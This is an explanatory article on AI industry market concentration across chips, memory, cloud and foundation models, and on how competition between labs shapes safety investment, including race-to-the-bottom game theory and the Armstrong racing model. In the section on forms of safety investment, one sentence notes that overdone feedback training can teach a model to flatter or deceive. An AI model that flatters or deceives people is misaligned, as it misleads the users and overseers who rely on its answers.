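# Market structure of the AI sector and how concentration shapes safety incentives

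## What market concentration is, and what counts as spending on safety

Market structure means how many firms sell in a market, how sales are divided among them, and how easily new firms can enter. It varies widely across the AI industry. Very few firms make the most advanced chips, and a handful of large companies rent out much of the computing power those chips provide. The companies that build the best-known AI models, by contrast, compete hard and often overtake one another. People who study the industry disagree about how this structure affects safety. Some expect competition to push developers to release models too early, while others expect it to reward careful developers. A third group thinks the number of firms matters much less than the rules they work under.

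The AI industry is a chain of layers, each supplying the next. Gambacorta and Shreeti, in *The AI Supply Chain*, count five: hardware, cloud infrastructure, training data, foundation models and applications. The OECD, an intergovernmental body for economic policy, describes how specialised suppliers sell materials and equipment to chipmakers, whose chips go into server racks run by data-centre operators. Cloud companies rent out time on those machines. Model developers use that time, and large collections of text, images and other data, to train foundation models, the large general-purpose models that many products are built on. Application firms pay for access to a finished model and use it to build products such as coding assistants. A company whose models are at or near the highest capability available, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, is called a frontier lab.

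### Measuring concentration

Market concentration is the degree to which a few firms hold most of a market. The usual measure is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squares of all firms' market shares in per cent. If four firms hold 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent of a market, the squares are 1,600, 900, 400 and 100, so the HHI is 3,000. Squaring gives extra weight to large firms, so the firm with 40 per cent of this market accounts for more than half of the index. A monopoly scores 100 squared, or 10,000, and a market of many tiny firms scores close to zero.

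Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score, which is easier to picture than the index itself. The four-firm market is equivalent to about three and a third equal-sized firms. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, uses this measure to compare very different layers of the AI supply chain.

American merger authorities treat a market as highly concentrated when its Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) is above 1,800. A market with five equal firms scores 2,000, while one with six scores 1,667. This threshold comes from the Department of Justice's *Guideline 1*, part of the Merger Guidelines that the department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) issued together in 2023. *Merger Guidelines* (Ferguson 2025), a memo from the FTC's chairman to its staff, confirmed that the guidelines remain in effect. If a merger leaves a market above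 1,800 and adds more than 100 points, the authorities presume that it harms competition, and the firms must rebut that presumption. A merger between firms with market shares of 20% and 10%, for example, would add 400 points (2 × 20 × 10). The agencies adopted the 1,800 threshold in 1982, loosened it in 2010 and restored it in 2023. It is a legal convention for screening mergers and has no special meaning for safety.

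A concentration index depends on accurate market shares, which are hard to establish for AI models. *Market Share Analysis for Closed-Weight and Open-Weight AI Models* (Thomas, 2026) examines four possible measures: turnover, downloads, web traffic and the volume of tokens (the word fragments in which developers meter use). Comparable data covering the whole market are difficult to obtain. An open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own machines, might rank first by downloads but account for very little turnover.

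Even a correct concentration score can be a poor guide to whether competition has weakened, because concentration can rise when an efficient firm wins customers. Akimitsu takes this caution from the economist Carl Shapiro but still finds the index useful for steps in the chain that no buyer can avoid. Akimitsu reports values from about 1,150 for the use of frontier models to 10,000 for the machines that print leading-edge chips.

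### Contestability

The larger problem is that the HHI depends on the period over which market shares are measured. Imagine a market in which two firms have each held half of sales for ten years and customers find it hard to switch. Its HHI is 5,000. Now imagine three firms selling AI models. The firm with the best model takes 70 per cent of sales, the other two take 15 per cent each, and the lead passes to a different firm every few months. On any given day the HHI is 5,350, so this market looks more concentrated than the duopoly, even though its leader is far more likely to lose its position. If shares are averaged over a period in which each firm has led for equally long, each firm holds a third and the HHI is 3,333.

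OpenAI's dominance of the model market in 2023 did not last. When Korinek and Vipra (2024) circulated a first draft of their study in September 2023, OpenAI held most of the market and its GPT-4 had a clear technological lead. A year later, they described the market as being in flux. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets*, a policy brief of June 2026, also finds that models stay among the best available for their price for only a few months.

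Market shares don't measure contestability, which is how easily a rival can enter a market or overtake its leaders. The economist William Baumol made the idea prominent in 1982 by arguing that a market with very few firms can still behave competitively if outsiders could enter at short notice. In a perfectly contestable market, entry and exit are free, newcomers have the same technology as incumbents, and no firm has to spend money it couldn't recover on leaving.

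Frontier AI is far from the pure case. Developing a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence that more than 100 experts helped to prepare. A developer whose model fails to sell gets little of that back. So one half of the definition can hold without the other. A market may be nearly closed to newcomers while existing firms keep overtaking one another, and it is probably this rivalry that weighs on a lab deciding whether to spend another month on tests.

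Stable market shares can also mislead in the other direction. Padilla writes in *Dominance in Motion* that a market share shows which firm is ahead, but not how hard it must work to stay there. Padilla gives the example of the five largest American technology companies, which spent 13.1 per cent of their revenue on research in 2000 and 13.2 per cent in 2022, despite growing enormously in between. Firms under little competitive pressure would have let that ratio fall. Padilla calls the evidence only suggestive, since a dominant firm may also spend on research to shut rivals out.

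*Assessing Antitrust Market Power for Digital Products* (Hovenkamp, 2026) argues that authorities should infer market power only from market shares that are durable and higher than usual, because low switching costs let customers move abruptly. *Measuring Dynamic Competition in Digital Markets* (Aoki, 2026) proposes a dashboard that tracks market power alongside entry, innovation, changes in rank, switching and access to key inputs. Neither proposal yields a single number to replace the HHI.

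### The forms of safety investment

Safety investment means the money, computing power or staff time a firm spends, or the delay it accepts, to make harm from its models less likely. The definition has to be broad because the largest sacrifice often doesn't appear in a budget.

Testing before release is the most familiar form of safety spending. Developers check whether a model could help someone carry out a dangerous task, such as making a biological weapon. They also have people try to find requests that get past its safeguards, which is known as red-teaming. This work requires specialists and computing power, and the time it takes delays revenue from a nearly finished product.

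If the tests turn up a problem, the developer may have to delay the model or abandon it. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, an analysis written at OpenAI, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) explain why delay can put a developer at such a disadvantage. The first company to sell a new technology may win customers who later find it inconvenient to switch, and it gets first pick of scarce hardware, data and researchers. A company that waits may lose all of this to a rival. They concede that going first is not always an advantage, since a latecomer can learn from the pioneer's research and mistakes. When it brings little advantage, developers lose little by waiting, and much of the reason to worry about racing disappears. Some developers now commit in advance to delay. OpenAI's framework, in the version that Bengio and colleagues summarise, commits the company to halt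 development of a model in its highest risk tier until specified safeguards are in place.

A developer loses revenue when it turns a customer away or declines to build something lucrative. Askell and colleagues give the example of facial recognition systems that could undermine civil liberties. Safeguards inside a product also cost money, though less. Filters that screen a model's inputs and outputs need extra computing power, and a stricter model can be less useful to people with harmless requests.

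Alignment research, the study of how to make models behave as their developers intend, competes for computing time with training the next model and serving paying customers, so a lab gives up more to do it whenever chips are scarce. Security, which is easier to overlook, covers protecting a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) from theft and stopping outsiders from subverting the system once it is running.

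Giving outside evaluators access may cost less than any of these, but it requires the developer to give up some secrecy and some control over who first hears of a flaw. As of February 2026, Bengio and colleagues found few outside assessments of whether developers follow their own safety frameworks, and no standardised audit.

A company's accounts don't show the full cost of safety, because the cost of a delay is lost sales and a refused contract may not be recorded at all. Some work also counts as both safety and product development. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a developer trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, which makes the model less likely to cause harm and more appealing to customers. Pushed too far, the same training can teach a model to flatter or deceive. Spending also doesn't measure how much a lab reduces risk. Bengio and colleagues report limited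 evidence on how well current practices reduce risk in the real world, so a lab could spend heavily on tests that miss the danger.

### Who bears the harm

How much a profit-seeking firm will spend on safety depends on who suffers when a model goes wrong. Some of the harm falls on the buyer, as when a company gives an AI agent access to its records and the agent deletes them. Buyers who expect such harm will pay less or go elsewhere, which gives the seller a reason to prevent it. But buyers have trouble judging the risk. Askell and colleagues point out that customers cannot judge the safety of aviation software for themselves, and a complex AI model is no easier to inspect.

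An accident can also damage the developer's reputation. Once it becomes public, it can drive away customers it didn't harm and lead to lawsuits or stricter regulation. This gives the developer a reason to spend on safety even when buyers know little about the product beforehand, provided that someone traces the accident to the developer.

The rest of the cost falls on third parties. Askell and colleagues give the example of Volkswagen's 2018 recall of more than 8,000 cars over a possible brake fault, which endangered pedestrians and other drivers as well as the cars' buyers. For AI, Bengio and colleagues cite sexual images of real people that users generate without their consent. The victims may never have been customers of any company involved. Economists call a cost that falls on people other than the buyer and seller an externality. Liability law could make the developer pay part of this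 cost, but it is unclear how well existing law can do this for AI, where several firms share responsibility and the cause of harm is often hard to trace.

Suppose another month of testing would cost a lab $10 million and prevent $50 million of expected harm: $4 million to buyers, $3 million to the lab's own reputation and $43 million to third parties. Society would gain from the test, but the lab would recover only $7 million even if its buyers were perfectly informed, so it would skip the test. If courts made the lab pay a tenth of the third-party harm, its benefit would rise to $11.3 million and the test would be worth running. Without that liability, a monopolist would skip the test too, because the calculation doesn't depend on having rivals.

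Safety spending can also fall short between a developer and the firms that build on its models. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one developer that supplies several competing application firms, and finds that the developer may spend too little on safety because it does not collect the full value its safety work creates for others.

Profit is not AI companies' only motive. To study a worst case, Askell and colleagues assume that it is, but they say they do not believe this, since the people who run and work at these companies care what their products do.

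### Two kinds of race

Adding competitors to the example changes both sides of the calculation. The month of testing might now cost $15 million, because customers switch to a rival that has already released its model. But the developer might also give more weight to harm to its buyers, because disappointed customers can now leave for a competitor.

If the first effect is stronger, the result can be a race to the bottom, in which rivals cut safety investment because each fears losing ground to the others, even if all of them would prefer that everyone took more care. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which gathered the judgements of 272 experts, calls this danger *competitive dynamics*. In a race to the top, rivals raise safety investment because buyers, staff or regulators reward it. Both terms describe whether safety investment is rising or falling, not whether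 it is sufficient, and a race to the top driven only by buyers' preferences could stop well short of what third parties need.

The positions differ on how safety investment responds to a change in the number of rivals or in the distance between them. Either can change without the other. A sixth lab might enter too far behind to affect competition among the leaders, or the number of labs might stay at five while the leader's advantage shrinks from a year to a month. Askell and colleagues note that a front-runner has less reason to trade safety for speed the further ahead it is, which suggests that a wide gap protects safety. Europe's top antitrust enforcer took a more favourable view of rivalry in September 2026, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*. If a lab's nearest rival has just closed to within a month, the first view suggests that the lab will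 spend less on safety, and the second suggests that it will spend more.

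## Who controls chips, cloud computing and frontier models

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google compete hard to sell models, but all three run them on chips from one manufacturer, TSMC in Taiwan, which prints those chips with machines from one company, ASML in the Netherlands. The supply chain is most concentrated at this early stage and becomes less so, unevenly, toward the finished product. Firms at different layers have also bought stakes in one another, so counting the companies at each layer overstates how many are independent.

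### Lithography

A lithography machine uses light to project a circuit pattern onto a silicon wafer. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch company ASML sells machines that use it.

The main barrier to entry is accumulated engineering, though patents and money also matter. An EUV machine makes its light by firing a laser at tiny droplets of molten tin, tens of thousands of times a second. Mirrors from the German company Zeiss steer the light, because ordinary lenses would absorb it. ASML shipped its first prototypes in 2006, and chipmakers began volume production with EUV only around 2019. Intel, Samsung and TSMC helped pay for the work by buying shares in ASML in 2012. Nikon and Canon, which make older kinds of lithography machine, gave up on EUV.

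A newcomer today would know that an EUV lithography machine can be built, but ten years still seems a fair guess for a firm starting from nothing. The most serious attempt is Chinese. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team in Shenzhen had a prototype that produced EUV light but had not yet made a working chip, and that the government wanted working chips by 2028.

### Advanced chipmaking

A foundry makes chips that other companies design. TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer, earned 72.5 per cent of the world's foundry revenue in the second quarter of 2026, according to TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026). Samsung came second with 5.9 per cent and China's SMIC third with 5.4 per cent. Those shares give an HHI of roughly 5,350, about three times the level at which American authorities call a market highly concentrated. The shares cover all foundry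 production, including cheap parts for televisions, so they probably understate TSMC's share of AI chip production.

TSMC's lead has been growing, even though rivals beat it to the newest manufacturing process. Counterpoint Research, which measures the market slightly differently, puts TSMC's share at 69 per cent in the last quarter of 2024 and 73 per cent in the first quarter of 2026. Intel and Samsung both had 2-nanometre chips on the market that quarter, according to TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026), while TSMC's first was not due until the third. Samsung's share of foundry revenue still fell in the following quarter, and TSMC's 3-, 4- and 5-nanometre lines were fully booked.

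One reason is yield, the proportion of chips on a wafer that work. Counterpoint reports that Samsung was still trying to raise the yield of its 2-nanometre process in mid-2026. Moving a design to another foundry also takes months of rework, because each process has its own design rules.

Even TSMC needs years to add capacity. It began building its first Arizona factory in 2021 and reached volume production there at the end of 2024, using a process it had already mastered in Taiwan. Rapidus, which Japan's government set up with industry in 2022 to make 2-nanometre chips, planned on five years to mass production despite having IBM's technology and large subsidies. An entrant without such backing would need longer.

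### High-bandwidth memory

An AI processor's speed is limited by how quickly memory can supply it with data, so designers put stacks of memory chips right beside it. Three firms make nearly all of this high-bandwidth memory (HBM). EconoTimes' *Samsung Narrows SK hynix’s HBM Revenue Lead as Share Reaches 33%* (2026) gives estimates that, in the second quarter of 2026, the South Korean firms SK Hynix and Samsung had 50 and 33 per cent of HBM revenue, and the American firm Micron had 18 per cent (the total is 101 because of rounding). SK Hynix's share had been 58 per cent one quarter earlier.

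Samsung may since have taken the lead. Kwon (2026), in *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석*, reports the investment firm Bernstein's estimate that Samsung sold $8.7 billion of HBM in the third quarter and SK Hynix $7.6 billion. These figures are rough because Bernstein worked them out from Korean export statistics. The likely cause of Samsung's lead is that SK Hynix had trouble with the signal timing of its newest memory, which delayed customers' approval and pushed volume production into the third quarter.

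HBM is another market in which the lead can change within months while outsiders remain shut out. HBM is an advanced form of DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers, and a firm has to be very good at making DRAM before it can attempt HBM. The same three companies took 87 per cent of all DRAM revenue in the third quarter, according to figures in *3분기 D램 매출 24.5% 증가…삼성 1위 수성·SK 43% 성장* (Park, 2026). In 2025, CXMT, a Chinese DRAM maker founded in 2016, was still developing a generation of HBM that SK Hynix had been producing since 2022.

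SK Hynix reported an operating margin of 80 per cent for the third quarter of 2026, on revenue more than four times higher than a year earlier. Profits that high would attract new competitors to almost any business they could enter. Buyers face an obstacle too. Hsiao (2026), in *SK Hynix's record quarter*, reports that the company now has long-term agreements with 14 major customers, and Park adds that such contracts cap the price on about half of all DRAM purchases. A small cloud company or new lab without one has to bid for what is left.

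### AI accelerators

Accelerators are the processors that train and run AI models. Nvidia, once known mainly for video game graphics chips (Koh, *Why is Nvidia king of the AI chip hill*, 2026), is now the largest supplier, but its share depends on the measure. Huxiu's *英伟达，“护城河”遭围攻* (August 2026) puts it at about 90 per cent of the accelerator market, and the OECD gives the same figure for graphics processors in 2023. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia’s rivals, from AMD to Google* (November 2026) reported that Nvidia supplies about three-fifths of AI computing power. The difference probably comes mostly from chips that Google and Amazon design for their own data centres, which add to the world's computing power but until recently were rarely sold on the open market.

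Nvidia's data-centre business took in $107.6 billion in the quarter it reported in November 2026, according to *Squeezing Neoclouds Pushes NVIDIA Back Toward Its Rivals* (Tunguz, 2026). AMD, the second-largest maker of graphics processors, had data-centre revenue of $6.7 billion in the latest quarter available to Huxiu in August, though that was more than double the figure a year earlier.

Software keeps many customers with Nvidia. Developers have written programs for CUDA, its programming platform, since 2007, and moving them to another company's chips takes time and reduces performance. Supply is also a barrier, because Nvidia's long relationship with TSMC secures it a large part of the most advanced manufacturing capacity. Nvidia also releases a new design almost every year. Huxiu puts the price of a top accelerator at about $30,000 and Nvidia's margin at 75 per cent, about 20 points above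 its nearest competitor's.

Nvidia's most serious challengers are its own customers. Tunguz attributes $60.1 billion of that $107.6 billion to hyperscalers, the very large cloud companies, which are building chips to replace Nvidia's. Google and Amazon have begun to sell theirs to other firms, and OpenAI is developing one with the chip company Broadcom. About 150 companies worldwide are working on more than 200 chip designs, many of them for inference (running finished models), where it is easier to compete than in training. Huxiu also reports that Google and Amazon still spend most of their capital budgets on Nvidia's products. For Google, this is hard to reconcile with an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the company held more AI computing power than any other at the end of 2025, largely because of its own chips, called TPUs.

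A rich company with a design partner can have a chip for its own use in two or three years. Selling chips widely takes far longer. Google had TPUs in its data centres in 2015 and is only now selling them widely. Jensen Huang's resignation as Nvidia's chief executive in November 2026 may speed up entry into the market. The Information's *AMD and Google Chip Away at Nvidia as Huang Exit Shakes Customers* reports that AMD and other smaller rivals were already winning customers. Huang's departure is likely to help them.

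China is becoming a separate market, partly because of American export controls. Domestic suppliers such as Huawei, Cambricon and Alibaba's chip unit passed half of Chinese AI chip sales in 2026, according to *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* (Li, 2026). As the title suggests, they have made less headway in chips for training the most advanced models.

### Cloud computing

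Businesses spent $168 billion on cloud infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, 55 per cent more than a year earlier. Amazon took 26 per cent of it, Microsoft 19 per cent and Google 16 per cent, a combined 61 per cent, according to Synergy Research Group figures reported in *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026). The OECD put the three firms' combined share at 74 per cent in 2023, but much of the apparent decline may come from a difference in method, since Synergy's total for the third quarter of 2025 was 62 per cent. Over the following year, Google gained three percentage points and Amazon lost three.

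These shares give cloud computing an HHI of only about 1,360, well under the American threshold. That figure understates concentration in cloud computing for AI, because it includes the ordinary storage and business computing that many firms can supply. Ownership of AI chips is more concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Google alone had about a quarter.

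Newcomers have nevertheless entered the market quickly. Synergy's top ten now includes SpaceX, with 3 per cent, and Anthropic, with 2 per cent. Anthropic rents most of its machines, so Synergy is presumably counting Anthropic's sales of access to its models. CoreWeave, a former cryptocurrency miner, also has 2 per cent. It is one of the neoclouds, young companies that rent out AI chips and little else. A company with money, chips and electricity can build fast. xAI, the AI developer that Elon Musk founded, had the first part of its Colossus data centre in Memphis running about four months after work began in 2024.

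Synergy's chief analyst, John Dinsdale, expects many of the newcomers to struggle to make a profit and some to merge. Many also depend on Nvidia for finance, and Nvidia has a strong interest in keeping them in business because they design no competing chips. Tunguz calculates that neoclouds and frontier labs accounted for 45.3 per cent of Nvidia's data-centre sales in one quarter and 44.1 per cent in the next, after Nvidia tightened its terms. Established customers also rarely switch provider. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) found that fewer than 1 per cent of cloud customers did so in a year.

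### Foundation models

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have the strongest public models in late 2026. Meta and SpaceX, which bought xAI earlier in the year, have the computing power to challenge them. Epoch AI tracks these five as the frontier developers with the most computing power. The best open-weight models come from Chinese developers. DeepSeek is the best known, and others include Alibaba (Qwen), Moonshot AI (Kimi) and Z.ai (GLM).

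These companies have quickly gained competitors. The OECD counted 9 developers of language models for tasks such as reasoning and coding in January 2024 and 47 in April 2026. The number of models in use rose from 22 to 453, and quality-adjusted prices fell by nearly 80 per cent.

The OECD also counts the developers on what it calls the AI Economic Frontier, meaning those with a model that offers the highest performance available at its price. The count has risen from 2 about three years ago to 8 now. It is a useful measure of choice for buyers, but it can include developers whose best models are cheap and only moderately capable. The number of firms that can build the most capable systems is closer to three.

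Those few differ from the other forty or so mainly in computing power. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) measures it in equivalents of the H100, an Nvidia chip. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had access to about 1.7 million, Anthropic probably a little over 1 million, and xAI between 600,000 and 700,000. All the AI chips ever sold amounted to about 20 million H100 equivalents. The five leading developers together probably used less than half of the world's working supply, leaving capacity for others to rent, but OpenAI and Anthropic were increasing their use faster than the industry was growing.

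The scarcity of researchers and data also makes it harder for new developers to enter the market. A lab with hundreds of millions of users learns from what they ask and where the model fails, and some owners of valuable text or images license them to only one developer. However, the OECD credits open-weight models with lowering the cost of entry, because a newcomer can start from a model that someone else has trained.

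xAI shows how long it takes to get near the front. Musk announced the company in July 2023. It needed about two years and tens of billions of dollars to produce models that could stand comparison with the leaders'. But in 2026 it agreed to rent the whole of Colossus 1, the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s, to Anthropic. Hardware on that scale had bought xAI a place in the contest without bringing enough customers to keep the machines busy, or at least none who would pay as much as Anthropic.

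### Applications

Starting an application company takes a few months and little capital, because developers pay for a model according to how much they use it. Thousands of developers have started one. Their products vary so widely, from legal research to companionship, that a single market share figure would mean little. Anysphere, founded in 2022, had passed $1 billion in annualised revenue by November 2025 with Cursor, a program that helps people write software.

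Cursor relied heavily on models from Anthropic and OpenAI, which sell their own coding tools, so its main suppliers were also its main competitors. The OECD warns about such arrangements and about large firms' advantages in distribution. Google can offer its assistant to everyone who uses its search engine or an Android phone, and Microsoft can add one to Office, while an independent firm has to win over each user itself. The OECD also expects security concerns to raise switching costs as AI agents become part of companies' systems, which would benefit large firms that can bundle models with security products.

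### How the layers are tied together

The largest cloud and chip companies own parts of the labs they supply. Microsoft held about 27 per cent of OpenAI after its restructuring in October 2025. Amazon had committed $8 billion to Anthropic by the end of 2024, and court documents made public in 2025 showed that Google owned about 14 per cent of Anthropic, without voting rights or a board seat. Microsoft and Amazon then each agreed to invest in the lab the other had backed. In November 2025 Microsoft and Nvidia agreed to invest up to $15 billion in Anthropic between them, and Anthropic agreed to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft. In February 2026 Amazon agreed to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI, and Nvidia agreed to invest $30 billion.

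Some of this money returns to the investor as revenue, because the lab spends much of its investment on the investor's cloud services or chips. The investor gains both a stake and a customer, which helps explain why cloud companies finance developers whose models compete with their own.

AI companies rent computing from their rivals even more freely. In April 2026 alone, Anthropic greatly expanded its deals with Amazon and Google and made a new one with CoreWeave, according to Epoch AI. Anthropic will also pay a company that sells a rival model up to $15 billion a year for xAI's Colossus 1 site and part of its Colossus 2 site. OpenAI, which once depended on Microsoft, now also rents from Google and Amazon, and Meta rents from Google.

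Google operates at more layers than anyone else. It designs and sells accelerators, owns more AI computing power than any other firm, runs the third-largest cloud, develops one of the three leading families of models and reaches billions of people through its own products. It also owns part of Anthropic. It does not manufacture its own chips or memory, so it has to compete for supply like everyone else. SpaceX has a similar but smaller combination of data centres, the Grok models and the social network X, where many people use Grok.

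All this requires spending that few companies can afford. The five largest US technology firms spent $400 billion on capital projects in 2025, and the OECD cites a forecast of $660 billion for 2026, a rise of 65 per cent. Epoch AI expected total spending on AI chips and data centres to approach $1 trillion a year during 2026, and noted in May that capital spending was already consuming most of the operating profits of the cloud companies that lead this investment. The spending is rapidly adding computing capacity. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, estimates that capacity has grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022.

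These ties can affect safety in at least two ways, one of which is the cost of delay. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, or about $4 billion a month. A lab spending that much needs new revenue on schedule, which makes a month of extra testing look expensive. The effect is smaller than the spending alone would suggest, because the lab can use the same chips to serve existing customers or train other models during the delay.

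Shared investors could also affect how hard the labs compete. An investor with money in both OpenAI and Anthropic gains little when one takes customers from the other, and might prefer less competition. It is doubtful that the investor could bring this about, since minority shareholders without board seats have limited influence. A cloud company that invests in both labs also earns more when they train larger models, whatever happens to its shares in them, so on balance the supply ties probably push the labs to develop models faster.

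### Competition inquiries

In 2024 and 2025, competition authorities examined whether these partnerships amounted to mergers, and mostly decided that they did not. The CMA closed its reviews of Amazon's and Google's links with Anthropic in late 2024. In March 2025 it found that Microsoft had material influence over OpenAI but had not gone on to gain control, so there was no merger to investigate. The European Commission had already concluded that Microsoft did not control OpenAI. Merger law applies to changes of control, and a minority stake combined with a large computing contract can create substantial dependence without one.

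In the United States, the FTC ordered the companies to provide documents. Its January 2025 staff report found that the agreements gave cloud companies rights to revenue, consultation and sensitive technical information, and required developers to spend much of the investment on the investor's services. The report raised concerns about developers' ability to switch suppliers, but it was a study and included no charges.

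More recent inquiries concern the conduct of the large firms themselves. The FTC has been examining Microsoft's cloud, software licensing and AI businesses, and was questioning Microsoft's competitors in February 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission began investigating whether Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds should face the stricter duties of the EU's Digital Markets Act, and gave itself about a year to decide. A month later it opened a case over Meta's WhatsApp terms, which shut out rival AI assistants. In Britain, a CMA panel recommended in July 2025 that the authority consider special rules for Amazon and Microsoft in cloud computing.

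Regulators have also made inquiries about chips. Nvidia said in its annual report of early 2025 that the French competition authority had collected information from it, and that regulators in the EU, the United States, Britain, China and South Korea had asked about its processor sales, its allocation of scarce supply and its investments in AI developers. Allocation is the most sensitive of these subjects because, while chips are short, a supplier that decides who gets them first also has some say in which labs can stay at the frontier.

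### The layers side by side

Entry times in the table are rough estimates for a well-funded newcomer.

| Layer | Main firms | Share | Ease of entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography | ASML | The only seller | Extremely hard; ten years or more |
| Advanced chipmaking | TSMC, then Samsung and Intel | TrendForce: TSMC 72.5% of all foundry revenue, Q2 2026 | Extremely hard; five years or more, even with state support |
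| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | EconoTimes: 50%, 33% and 18% of revenue, Q2 2026 | Very hard for outsiders, though the three overtake one another |
| AI accelerators | Nvidia, then Google, AMD and Amazon | Huxiu: Nvidia about 90% of the market, August 2026; Hindustan Times: about 60% of AI computing power, November 2026 | Hard; two or three years for a firm's own use, much longer to sell widely |
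| Cloud computing | Amazon, Microsoft, Google | Haranas: 26%, 19% and 16%, Q3 2026 | Moderate; a year or less with capital, chips and power, but customers seldom switch |
| Foundation models | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google; Meta and SpaceX; DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Z.ai | No reliable figure; OECD: 47 developers, 8 of them on the price-quality frontier, April 2026 | Hard at the frontier, about two years and tens of billions of dollars; much easier behind it |
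| Applications | OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and thousands of smaller firms | No meaningful single figure | Easy to start, within months; hard to reach users without an existing product |

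## The case that more competitors mean less safety

The leading labs overtake one another every few months, and many researchers think this pressure makes them less careful. A lab that skips a month of testing moves ahead of its rivals, who can regain their places by skipping tests too. Once they all have, their ranking is much the same as before, but every model is more dangerous. Askell and colleagues treat this race to the bottom as a collective action problem, because each lab benefits from skipping tests itself but all of them are worse off when they all do it.

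Suppose two labs earn 8 each if both take care and 4 each if both cut corners. If only one cuts corners, it earns 10 and the careful lab earns 2. Whatever a lab expects of its rival, it earns more by cutting corners, so both end up with 4. More generally, a lab that thinks its rival will take care with probability p will take care itself only if

p·a + (1 − p)·b > p·c + (1 − p)·d

Here a is the lab's payoff when both labs take care, b its payoff when it alone takes care, c its payoff when it alone cuts corners, and d its payoff when both cut corners. Raising p, a or b, or lowering c or d, makes care more attractive. In the example, trusting the rival doesn't make care the better choice, because cutting corners has the higher payoff even if the rival is certain to take care. A penalty of 3 for cutting corners would change the 10 to 7 and the 4 to 1, and both labs would then take care. A close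 race makes care less attractive because it raises c, the payoff for being the only lab to cut corners.

Price wars have the same structure as a race to cut safety. The firms would all prefer high prices, but none can trust the others to keep prices up. Most people welcome price wars because customers gain, whereas the public loses along with the firms when labs cut safety. People who think more competitors mean less safety can therefore still want labs to compete hard on price and features while agreeing on a minimum level of safety.

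### The Armstrong model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this argument mathematically. In the model, n teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

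A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e, the enmity, measures how much the team minds losing. The team doesn't care who wins if e = 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if e = 1.

Suppose that everyone knows everyone's capability, and that the leader is ahead of the runner-up by D. If the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up can win only by choosing a level below s − D, so overtaking is worth slightly less than s − D to it. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The runner-up will hold back as long as

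s(1 − e) ≥ s − D, which simplifies to s ≤ D/e.

The leader therefore chooses a safety level of s = D/e, or full safety if its lead, D, is larger than e. If it took any more care, the runner-up would be tempted to cut safety to overtake it. With e = 1 and a lead of 0.2, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2, and the risk of disaster is 80 per cent. If e falls to 0.5, the same lead allows a safety level of 0.4.

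The number of teams matters because it affects the lead. Armstrong and colleagues draw each capability at random, with equal probability, from the range between 0 and m. On average, n random points divide that range into n + 1 equal gaps, so the expected lead is m/(n + 1). When m is no greater than e, the lead is never large enough for full safety, and the average risk is

1 − m/(e(n + 1)).

With m = e = 1, the risk is 67 per cent for two teams and 83 per cent for five. The table also shows the risk for two other numbers of teams, and the risk when no team knows any team's capability, including its own.

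| Teams | Average lead | Risk, capabilities known | Risk, capabilities unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.33 | 67% | 50% |
| 3 | 0.25 | 75% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.17 | 83% | 80% |
| 10 | 0.09 | 91% | 90% |

Nobody has measured m or e for real labs, so these figures aren't forecasts. They also come from a harsh version of the race. When m is large, skill matters much more than cutting corners, and the risk is far lower. With m = 5, e = 0.5 and known capabilities, the risk still rises with the number of teams, from about 10 per cent for two teams to 22 per cent for five.

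### What the teams know

Armstrong and colleagues found that information about capabilities can make the race more dangerous. Teams are safest when they know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. A team that learns it is just behind the leader has a strong reason to cut safety to catch up, and the leader has to cut its own safety in response.

More teams can lower the risk when capability matters greatly and each team knows only its own. With m = 5 and e = 0.5, the risk falls from 3.0 per cent with two teams to 1.3 per cent with five. Only weak teams take chances in this case, and the best of five teams is less likely to be weak than the best of two. If the same teams could see one another's capabilities, adding teams would raise the risk. Real labs are probably somewhere between these two cases, since they can test each other's released models but know less about unreleased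 ones.

These results also depend on the highest score always winning. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models a race between two states in which luck also affects who wins. With no luck, the model reproduces the Armstrong result for known capabilities. As luck matters more, cutting corners improves a state's odds less, so both states generally take more care. Knowing the rival's capability then becomes safer than secrecy, because many rivals discover that their capabilities are too far apart for racing to be worthwhile.

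They illustrate the point with the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the American and British governments were much more confident that a bomb would work, and the United States put speed first. Wartime fear of Germany would also explain much of that change, so the example supports the model only loosely.

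### The argument for a safe lead

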